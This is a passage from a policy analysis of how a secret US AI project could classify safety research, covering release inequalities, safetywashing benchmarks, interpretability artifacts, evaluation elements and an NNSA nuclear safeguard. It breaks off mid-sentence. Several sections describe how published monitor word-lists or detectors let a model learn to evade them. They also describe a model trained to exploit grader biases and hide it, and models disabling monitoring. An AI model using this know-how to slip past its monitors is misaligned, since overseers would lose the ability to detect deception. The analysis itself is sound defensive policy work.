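DoD gives drafters detailed questions for a lead-time test. To judge uniqueness, drafters consider which information only the United States has, whether other countries have had comparable success, and what would help them achieve it. To judge lead time, they consider how long the work took, how much effort it required, and whether the result came from a concerted push or gradual development. They then estimate how much sooner the project could have finished if the team had known the details at the start, and which details would have saved the most time. They also estimate how long the lead will remain a real advantage and how long secrecy can preserve it.

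The question about details is the most useful for AI, because project staff can answer it from their own records. Suppose a team spends eleven months testing forty versions of a training method before discovering that its success depends on the order of the training data. A rival who learned that fact could skip most of those eleven months. Under the lead-time test, the fact would correctly be a classified element, and the rest of the work might need no protection.

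Suppose a team spends three years building a reliable detector for deception. Only the United States has it, no other country is close, and publishing it would save other developers three years of work. Every answer to DoD's questions favors secrecy, even though the time saved is the main reason to publish. Drafters could partly correct this by counting only how much sooner a disclosure would let a rival build a more capable system.

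### Effect of release

An effect test compares the good that a disclosure would do with the harm. In its simplest form, officials release a finding when the expected safety gain to outside developers exceeds the expected harm from lost lead time:

N × a × g > L × h

- N is the number of outside developers who could use the finding.
- a is the probability that any one of them adopts it because of the release.
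- g is the expected harm that each adopting developer avoids.
- L is the number of months of lead that the project expects to lose.
- h is the expected harm from each lost month.

Both sides need to be measured in the same unit. The example below uses serious incidents, and all its numbers are invented. A project has built a detector that warns when a model is hiding an error from its operators. The full paper includes a method for generating training examples that would also help a rival train stronger models. A shorter version describes the detector but omits that method.

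| Invented quantity | Full paper | Shorter paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outside developers who could use it (N) | 6 | 6 |
| Probability that each adopts it because of the release (a) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Incidents avoided per adopting developer (g) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected safety gain | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Months of lead lost (L) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per lost month (h) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0.80 | 0.20 |
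| Gain minus harm | −0.20 | +0.28 |

On these numbers, officials should withhold the full paper and release the shorter one. They would find it very hard to estimate h, the harm from a lost month, but they might not need a precise figure. If the other numbers stay the same, the shorter paper is the best choice for any value of h between 0.08 and 0.96. Officials can therefore make some decisions with only rough estimates, particularly when they compare several versions of a document.

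The effect test also gives the right result for the three-year deception detector. The time other developers save counts as a gain, and as a loss only to the extent that it brings a rival's stronger system closer. A company that is both a rival and a likely adopter appears on both sides of the inequality.

Reviewers are likely to go wrong if they consider only a single finding. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cite research on image generation that people later used to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. They also cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that some critics thought would be of little use for automated disinformation because its text was hard to steer. Other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. That is sensible, but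 it makes L much harder to estimate because officials have to guess what rivals will invent next.

The inequality also needs adjusting to fit the law. A finding that helps nobody and harms nobody fails it, because the benefit of release does not exceed the harm. Under Executive Order 13526, that finding would stay unclassified, because nobody could describe any damage from its release. Officials could therefore use the inequality to decide whether to release information that is eligible for classification, but not to make other information eligible.

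### An attempt to measure the difference

Ren and colleagues tried to use measurement instead of judgment to decide what counts as safety research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.

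They then used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing many measurements with a few numbers. The first principal component, PC1, is the set of weights that produces the widest spread among the models when each model's benchmark scores are multiplied by the weights and added up. The total is the model's capability score:

capability score of model i = (B × PC1)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3 percent of that in the scores of base models, which have not gone through post-training.

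Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

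| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives good answers in conversation | 0.787 |
| GPQA | The model answers graduate-level science questions | 0.777 |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 0.332 |
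| Three jailbreak tests | The model resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | The model does not simply repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP | The model lacks knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | −0.811 to −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured general capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing". They also found that a benchmark's subject matter was a poor guide to whether it measured capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both test machine ethics, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI.

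Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them. The models are now several generations old. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the more capable models did worse. Scores on tests graded by an AI model also tended to correlate with one another, whatever the tests were supposed to measure, so part of any correlation may come from a test's format. Desai and colleagues caution that their method does not explain what causes these patterns.

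Wang and colleagues tested models that can act through software tools and found that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios varied with the models included. It was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, although the sample was too small to establish that the relationship had really changed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and its own measure of safety. Safety may also not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found to have low correlations with capability. Many of these also had little correlation with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests.

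These correlations don't show what would happen if a project published a method, because the models being compared differ in size, training data and post-training all at once. Larger models may do better on a truthfulness test mainly because they know more. A new method that made any model check its claims might improve truthfulness without adding to its other abilities, and no one could predict that from the old correlation of 0.812. A defense against jailbreaks might depend on a cheaper way of training, which rivals could use to build stronger models even though jailbreak resistance correlates negatively with capability.

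Ren and colleagues give an example of how comparing methods differs from comparing models. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it also rewards accuracy itself. Researchers can use it to compare techniques on a single model. Across many chat models, however, its correlation with accuracy was 0.955, so it mostly measured the models' capability.

An experiment on a single model would be better evidence about a method. Researchers could measure the model's safety and capability before and after applying the method, with everything else held fixed. They still would not know whether outsiders already had the method, how many outsiders could use it, or what those outsiders would build with it.

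A low or negative correlation also does not mean that a document is safe to publish. WMDP has the most negative correlations in the table because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects. Ren and colleagues point out that this makes WMDP hard to use for safetywashing, but a document about those subjects could still be very dangerous to release. In a guide, the correlations would be most useful for checking claims that a result is about safety. If a larger model would get the same improvement without the new method, the reviewer should ask for other evidence. The study provides no such check for transparency research, which includes much of interpretability, because Ren and colleagues found no well-established benchmarks for it.

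### The argument that the two cannot be separated

Some people doubt that any test could work, because they think alignment knowledge is also capability knowledge. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To align a system, researchers have to make it follow people's intentions more reliably.
2. A more reliable system can do more useful work, whatever its user wants it for.
3. Anyone who reads about an alignment method can use it to get that extra work, whether or not they care about safety.
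4. A rival that gets safety methods for free can move its own researchers to capability work.
5. Releasing alignment knowledge therefore always helps rivals build stronger systems, so a guide cannot release it and still protect capability.

Each premise has some support. Ren and colleagues note that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy those preferences also rewards it for being capable. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this is true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method. *Position* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods, but it opposes stopping alignment research because poorly aligned systems also cause harm. On free-riding, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the view that safety discoveries become public goods, which benefit even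 developers who have fallen behind.

Differential development means speeding up safety work relative to capability work. Its advocates can accept that the two overlap, because they need only show that some methods improve safety much more than capability. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general.

Researchers can also look for safety methods that don't give users finer control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes "worst-case AI safety", a research program that would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without developing techniques for controlling a system's behavior in detail. It also points to AI control, which aims to limit the damage a misaligned system can do. A method for keeping an untrusted model away from sensitive computers adds little to what the model can do, so the second premise applies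 to it only weakly. The paper treats the effect of alignment work on misuse as an empirical question and recommends that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of dual-use risk. A secret project could require that assessment with each paper its researchers submit for release.

The free-riding premise depends on what the rival would have done without the method. If it would have assigned fifty people to safety, a free method might let it move some of them to other work. If it would have assigned nobody, there is no one to move, and any safety improvement is a gain. However, a developer that spends nothing on safety may also be unlikely to adopt the method.

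*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to treat the two kinds of progress differently. If competition makes developers replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work. This argument supports withholding capability knowledge more directly than releasing alignment knowledge, because it is about the benefits of going slower. An advocate of differential development would need a separate estimate of how much a particular release would speed up rivals.

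The premises of the inseparability argument do not fully support its conclusion. They give reason to expect that most releases reduce lead time somewhat, but they do not show that this loss is always greater than the safety gain. In the invented example, publishing the shorter paper reduces the lead by half a month and is still worthwhile. The argument does rule out a guide that treats the word "alignment" as proof that a document contains no capability knowledge.

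### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe examine a similar problem, in which the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people trying to stop them. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its larger GPT-2 models. Critics of the delay often borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them.

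Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway.

These conditions are often missing elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to install locks that had no master key, so publication did little to protect existing buildings. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be similarly hard to fix, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people cannot easily stop recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant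 fraction of cases.

Publication helps attackers most when they can use the knowledge but would not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that could almost have discovered it, code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford the training. A classification guide should therefore have separate entries for the idea behind a method, the code and the trained model. AI systems that could write working code from a published paper would let less skilled attackers use the idea, so its entry might need to become stricter.

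Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with the usual lead-time test on one point. They think researchers should choose a rule they would want the whole field to follow, rather than excuse a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. But a government project cannot set the rule for private companies outside it. If a company is about to publish a method, classifying the project's version would protect very little, so officials should consider the company's plans when estimating lead time.

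Their main analysis concerns deliberate misuse and leaves out wider benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth. In an appendix, they suggest that it could also apply to accidents, where the remedy may be to repair the technology. Alignment research often deals with problems of this kind. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, but it cannot repair copies that other people have downloaded. Publishing an alignment failure is therefore likely to be safer when most of the affected models are still under their developers' control.

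### Vulnerability knowledge as a third class

A guide that recognized only alignment and capability knowledge would have no good place for a collection of successful jailbreaks. Developers need such a collection to test their safeguards. It would hardly help a rival build a stronger model, so a reviewer might classify it as alignment knowledge and release it. Attackers could then use the prompts to get dangerous help from existing models. The reported way around Fable 5's safeguards was the same kind of knowledge.

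Many alignment findings describe how a safeguard fails, or could help someone make it fail. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss Grover, a model built to study artificial news articles. After a detector had removed the articles it recognized, the rest were harder to detect. Anyone with free access to the detector could use it to select articles that evade it. Publishing a complete deception detector could create the same problem, because another developer, or perhaps a model itself, might learn to avoid whatever it detects.

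DoD's guide-writing process already provides a way to handle this, because drafters assess vulnerabilities separately from lead time. They identify a system's weak points and consider how knowing them would help an enemy plan countermeasures. They also consider whether secrecy can protect a weakness or it is inherent in the system, and whether the response to a countermeasure would be obvious to outsiders. Drafters of an AI guide could ask whether a jailbreak depends on one faulty filter or works on nearly every model. The developer might repair a single filter in days, but a jailbreak that works on nearly every model might have to stay secret much longer, and attackers would have a better chance of discovering it independently.

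The release inequality needs another term for this harm:

N × a × g > L × h + v

Here v is the expected harm from attackers who use the weakness before developers fix it. Suppose the shorter paper in the invented example also includes a list of prompts that fooled its detector. The list does not change the lead time, so the expected harm from lead time stays at 0.20 incidents. If the list adds 0.50 incidents through attacks, the total harm rises to 0.70, more than the expected gain of 0.48. Officials should publish the paper without the list and reconsider once developers have fixed the weakness.

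Researchers already make similar choices on a small scale. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) presents a method for producing safe responses to harmful requests. The paper uses public models and datasets but does not release the unsafe model components trained for the method, to avoid making harmful capabilities easier to obtain.

Vulnerability knowledge also differs from capability knowledge in who needs to receive it. A project that classifies a capability method wants to keep it from other developers, but it may urgently need to warn those developers about a weakness they share. In computer security, researchers usually tell the manufacturer before they tell the public. Warning the company first would be harder for a government project that classified the weakness, because a company engineer without a security clearance could not receive the warning. The project's guide would need an unclassified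 statement, or a fast way to clear the engineer, so that the company could fix the model before an attacker found the weakness.

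## Interpretability tools and findings

Interpretability has no established benchmark, so a reviewer would have to decide from a paper's contents whether it was really about safety. This is difficult because an engineer who can see why a model hides a mistake may also see how to train a better model. The decision gets easier if the guide splits the work into elements, because some elements reveal much more about a secret model than others.

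### Five elements

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that it updates layer by layer.

The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a probe. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, such as lying, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A probe detects only the property they chose. A sparse autoencoder, which is more general, is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The few active entries, called features, often match ideas a person would recognize, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The full set of features is called a feature dictionary.

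A guide would first list the fact that a technique works, such as that a probe can detect lying in the project's models. Rivals would learn from this which technique to pursue, but nothing about the models' size or training. The guide would then list the general method, meaning the formulas and steps, which researchers can usually write down without mentioning a particular model.

The third is code that runs the method at frontier scale. A very large model runs on many chips, and code that extracts its activations has to match how the project divides the model among them. A rival could learn about the project's hardware and architecture from the code, and might reuse parts of it for training.

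Artifacts trained on one secret model are the fourth element. A simple probe has one weight for every number in an activation, so anyone who has the probe can count the weights and learn the model's width. A feature dictionary reveals the width too, and a set with one dictionary per layer also reveals the number of layers. From those two figures an outsider can estimate the model's size. A common rule of thumb for an ordinary transformer is:

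parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For a hypothetical model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this rule gives about 64 billion parameters. It doesn't work for models that use only part of their network for each token. Artifacts can also expose training data, because researchers often work out what a feature means by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly. If they keep those passages with the dictionary, they may be keeping secret training text. A reviewer cannot black out the sensitive sentences in an artifact, because it is a block of numbers.

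The fifth element is findings about the model, which range from harmless to very revealing. The finding that the model can tell when someone is testing it doesn't reveal the model's dimensions, but a rival can learn what training data to collect from a finding that traces a skill to particular documents.

### Induction heads and a later architecture

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, components that help a transformer copy patterns from its prompt. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. The researchers argued that this kind of copying accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Their work explained how transformers operate and had no obvious engineering use.

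In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) set out to improve state space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation for long texts but had been worse at predicting language. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, called H3, whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

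Fu and colleagues took a way of testing models from the research on induction heads. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence of 30. In the second, it saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to supply the number that went with a given letter. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the second task, so that task is older than the work on induction heads.

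Attention scored 100 percent on both tasks. The better of two existing state space models scored 35.6 percent on the first and 86 percent on the second. The researchers concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token after a particular event and to compare tokens across a sequence, so they built H3 to do both. H3 scored 100 percent on the first task and 99.8 percent on the second.

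They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| S4D (older) | 24.9 | (not given) |

A standard transformer scored 20.6. On its own, H3 nearly matched that score and was three points better than the best older design. But when the researchers added two attention layers to each design, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces fell to 0.2 points, probably because attention already supplied the missing abilities. The paper's other main contribution, a faster way of running these models, came from work on chips, not interpretability.

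*Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, later cited both H3 and the work on induction heads. Fu and colleagues needed no code, feature dictionary or model weights from Anthropic, so a guide that classified only code and artifacts would have left everything they borrowed unclassified. To stop them, officials would have had to classify a general finding about transformers, which would have kept it from other safety researchers too. A reviewer in 2022 would also have had to guess that the finding would be useful to people working on a different architecture.

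### Choosing training data with interpretability tools

More recent work uses interpretability tools to improve training. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used feature dictionaries to choose examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They first looked for features that were active in most of a small set of sample problems. They then amplified each feature in turn and kept the ones that most improved the model's answers. Finally, they scored a large pool of training examples by how strongly each activated the chosen features, and trained the model on the highest-scoring ones.

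| Model | Math score, full dataset | Math score, random selection | Math score, chosen by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 58.7 | 61.1 |

On Gemma, the smallest model, the method beat training on the full dataset while using half the data. On Qwen3, which started with the highest score, it improved on the full dataset by only 0.3 points. Shi and colleagues used public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama but had to train their own for Qwen3.

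In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) took an open feature dictionary for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained a new 1.38-billion-parameter model to predict the dictionary's features as well as the next token. The new model matched ordinary training with 21.5 percent fewer tokens, but each token required more computation, so the overall saving in computation would be smaller. This matters for a classification guide because a dictionary can help a rival even if the model it came from is old, small and public.

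Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) report in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* that using a sparse autoencoder to pick a varied set of training examples improved capabilities and lowered training costs.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced model components back to their training data by estimating how much each training sample had contributed to the induction heads in models of 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, and many were documents in formats such as LaTeX and XML. When the researchers repeated those samples during training, the heads formed sooner, and when they removed them, the heads formed later, though they ended up about equally strong either way. Changing the same number of random samples had no such effect on timing. If a secret project did the same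 for a valuable skill, anyone who saw its list of influential samples could use it as a guide to what data to buy.

These gains are modest and come from experiments on models far smaller than those at the frontier, but they may grow. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, argues that close study of attention has already led to "numerous fundamental improvements", though much of that study was informal. The essay urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. The more such methods they find, the harder it will be to release interpretability work as though it were only about safety.

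### Sorting a current paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a new way to read a model's activations and applies it to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic summarized the work for general readers in *A global workspace in language models* on July 6, 2026. The paper contains most of the five elements, so it is good practice for someone drafting a guide.

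The fact that the technique works is that researchers can read words a model is disposed to say but may never write. The general method, called the Jacobian lens, starts with the effect of a small change in an activation. If h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, the researchers calculate how changing it would alter the final layer at the same position and every later one. They average the results over a thousand prompts:

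J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h from that layer, they multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale the result, and apply W, the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Nothing in the formula is specific to Claude. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Its author could write the code without access to Anthropic's systems, but code for running the lens on Claude would have to work with Anthropic's own software.

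The matrices J(ℓ) for Claude are artifacts. There is one for each layer, and each has as many rows and columns as the model's activations have dimensions, so outsiders could learn the model's width and number of layers from a complete set. Each matrix also roughly approximates everything the model does after that layer.

Most of the paper consists of findings. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's readouts even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the readouts of a comparison model without the hidden goal, or when an older technique, the logit lens, was used on the model with the hidden goal. This result is clearly alignment knowledge, and other developers could use it to look for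 hidden goals in their own models.

The researchers also did not disclose how many layers Claude has. They reported results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 so that readers could treat the numbers as percentages. A classified project could copy this practice, whether or not secrecy was a motive for it here.

Some findings could help people evade a monitor. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues searched a model's readouts for words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly". If a company used a similar list to monitor a model in use, publishing that list would let another developer train a model to keep those words out of its readouts without making it any more honest.

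The last part of the paper describes a training method in which the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with ethical principles suited to the situation. In later tests, the model was not asked to reflect, but its score for dishonesty about invented software bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and its score for carrying out deceptive instructions fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts in its activations, the scores rose to 0.22 and 0.23, respectively.

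A government project would have good reason to share those results. But the paper calls the method general-purpose, and relates it to earlier work in which training models on written reasoning made them better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A rival might replace the ethical principles with advice on mathematics or programming. No one would know how well that worked without trying it, so a reviewer should treat this part as a mixed item even though all its tests concern honesty.

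### The argument over publishing

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways that research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network could advance capabilities. Researchers might discover an improvement directly, though Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case. The researchers' findings might inspire someone else's capability research, as the work on induction heads had. Interpretability tools might also help engineers see more quickly whether a change in training had the intended effect.

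Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the more useful a tool is for alignment, the more useful it is for capabilities. If so, interpretability may have had little effect on capabilities up to 2023 only because the tools were weak. They also expect a few findings to account for most of the impact, so a project that had safely released five minor results would have learned little about the risk of releasing a major one.

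The arguments for publication are that alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, and that publishing brings criticism and attracts newcomers. A government would care less about some of the benefits, such as academic careers, but more about outside criticism, because only a few people would have clearance to check the project's results.

They recommend showing risky work to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. They consider foundational insights the riskiest, detection methods such as probes less risky, and new examples of a known mechanism to carry very little risk.

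The researchers who contributed opinions disagreed about whether to keep interpretability findings secret. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because he thought the field was still bad at interpretability and needed many more people, but he would still ask whether a result directly helps capability researchers without helping anyone understand models. Stephen Casper noted that techniques for making models easier to interpret often make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish those. A contributor identified only as Lucius was more worried. He thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and that anyone who understood that much could probably make far more capable systems. He wanted researchers to arrange vetting and confidentiality agreements before such a discovery, and a classified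 project would have both from the start.

Much of the later debate was about who would use a new insight first. Some researchers expect most general insights to benefit capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. Others reply that developers already have many ways to improve their models and gain little from one more, while a workable alignment method is rare and so worth much more. The small gains on Llama and Qwen3 fit the second view, but they are weak evidence about what a breakthrough would do.

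Withholding code has a particular drawback, because software improves when many people use it, report faults and add to it. A project could keep the version for its own models secret and publish a version for open models, which outsiders could then improve.

### Whether general methods count as basic research

The formula for the Jacobian lens would be a good candidate for the executive order's basic research exclusion, because it applies to transformers in general and an outsider can test it on a public model. The case for exclusion would be weaker if the project had developed the method to monitor its own models, because officials could cite that use as a clear relation to national security.

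The exclusion also fits badly with Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking, because the foundational insights they consider riskiest are the most likely to count as basic research. One of their examples is superposition, the way a network appears to store more concepts than it has separate places for. They think a breakthrough in understanding it could greatly improve interpretability and might also cut the computing power transformers need by a factor of ten. Officials could easily describe the damage from releasing such a result, but they might struggle to show that it was not basic research until somebody had used it to build something.

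The guide should therefore not rely on the exclusion alone for general methods. It could state that a method is unclassified once project staff have reproduced it on a publicly available model. Passing this quick test shows that the method does not depend on secret details. The test will miss some valuable results, because some effects are stronger in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, found that larger models were generally better at holding a concept in mind on request.

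### Sample entries

The entries below are invented. They assume a separate line of the guide covers any finding that has made the project's models more capable or cheaper to train.

| Element | Status | Reason | Expiry event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a. An interpretability method, and the fact that it works, once staff have reproduced the result on a publicly available model | Unclassified | None: outsiders can test the method without learning about the project's models | Not applicable |
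| 2b. Code that runs an interpretability method on the project's models | Secret | 1.4(e): the code shows how the project divides its models among chips | The project retires the computing system that runs the code, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner |
| 2c. Probes, feature dictionaries and lens matrices made from a project model | Secret | 1.4(e): they reveal the model's dimensions and could help a rival train another model | The government publishes that model's weights, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner |
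| 2d. A description of misbehavior that staff found in a project model, without true layer numbers, training examples or instructions for causing it | Unclassified | None: other developers can look for the same problem | Not applicable |
| 2e. The words, features or thresholds that a working monitor uses to detect deception | Secret | 1.4(g): a developer or a model could learn to avoid them | The project replaces the monitor, or December 1, 2031, whichever is sooner |

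If Gurnee and colleagues had written their paper inside such a project, they could have published the formula under 2a after reproducing it on an open model. They could have described the hidden goal under 2d, giving the layers as percentages. The matrices would have stayed secret under 2c. Entry 2e would have covered the list of suspicious words only if a working monitor used it. None of the five entries covers the reflection training, which officials would have to judge as a training method.

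## Evaluation methods and results

Evaluators, unlike interpretability researchers, can report that a model is dangerous without explaining how it works or how it was built. A secret project could share many of its evaluation results if its classification guide separated them from the rest of the test.

### Six elements

Suppose the project tests whether a model can break into a copy of a power company's computer network. The guide would need separate lines for six elements:

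- the fact that the test exists
- the threat it addresses
- the task items, here the copied network, the instructions and the marking scheme
- the elicitation method, which is how testers draw out the model's best performance
- the score
- the threshold, meaning the score at which officials act, perhaps by delaying the model's release

| Element | What other developers gain from publication | What rivals gain | What attackers gain |
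|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reason to run a similar test | Little, unless the subject is a surprise | Little |
| Threat | A danger to check for in their own models | A sign of what US officials fear | A hint about which attacks AI might make easier |
| Task items | A test they can run at once | Material to train a model on | In weapons and cyber tests, a list of steps worth attempting |
| Elicitation method | More accurate tests | Ways to get more work out of any model | Ways to get more dangerous help from existing models |
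| Score | A figure to compare with their own | The size of the American lead | Which model is most worth stealing |
| Threshold | A standard they could adopt | How much danger the US government tolerates | How capable a model can be before officials step in |

Test items can become unreliable once they are published. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes the items and their answers, a model may memorize them. Its score then rises although its abilities have not changed. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The error is more serious in a test of honesty, where it makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore often publish a few examples and withhold the rest.

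Officials can classify a held-back item only if they can describe how its release would damage national security, and they would struggle to do so for most honesty tests. The project could withhold those items without classifying them, but it would need a legal ground to refuse a request for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

The elicitation method is usually capability knowledge. Testers may give a model better tools, write more effective instructions or train it further on similar tasks, and a company selling a coding assistant would want to do the same. But readers cannot interpret a score without knowing something about elicitation. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

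P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. The guide could mark the number of attempts and the time limit as releasable, and classify the tools and instructions that raised the single-attempt success rate.

A guide also needs to classify scores and thresholds consistently. If officials publish a threshold of 60 percent and announce that a model has crossed it, anyone can work out that the model scored at least 60 percent. This is an association, a classified fact that readers can derive from two released ones.

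### Tendencies and abilities

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as how often it lies to a user about a software bug. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation shows what a particular system can do, and nuclear officials presume that this kind of information about weapons is secret. Outsiders would learn much less about how far ahead a project is from how often its model lies, and other developers could use that result as a warning.

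The task items differ even more between capability and alignment evaluations. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists have to list the steps where a builder would most need help, along with the correct answers. An attacker might learn more from that list than from the model. Officials could classify the list under reason (h), weapons of mass destruction, and any question drawing on nuclear weapon design could be Restricted Data. An alignment item is more likely to describe a fictional office where the model finds an embarrassing email.

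Some tests measure both alignment and capability. If researchers test whether a model could disable its monitoring software, a high score is an urgent warning to other developers, but it also reveals a vulnerability. The project might release the warning and share the details only with developers who could fix the problem.

### A nuclear test and a public safeguard

Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, tested Claude models in a secure environment to find out whether they might help someone build a nuclear weapon. They then wrote a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could receive. The secret testing helped produce a safeguard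 that Anthropic described publicly in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025).

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. In a preliminary test on several hundred artificial conversations, it flagged about 95 percent of those about weapons and none of the harmless ones. Anthropic began running it on real conversations with Claude and offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

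The public therefore knows that the test exists, what threat it addresses and roughly how well the filter works. Anthropic did not publish the NNSA's questions, its methods or Claude's scores. Readers cannot tell how much help the model would give without the filter, and real conversations may be harder to sort than artificial ones. The indicator list is still worth copying, because the specialists wrote a new document for engineers who needed to act on the results instead of trying to cut secrets out of a finished test report.

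### Executive Order 14409

The government has been much less open about its program for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. President Trump established the program on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, the source of the classified benchmarking process and the "covered frontier model" designation. In section 3 of the order, the White House also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers can use it to:

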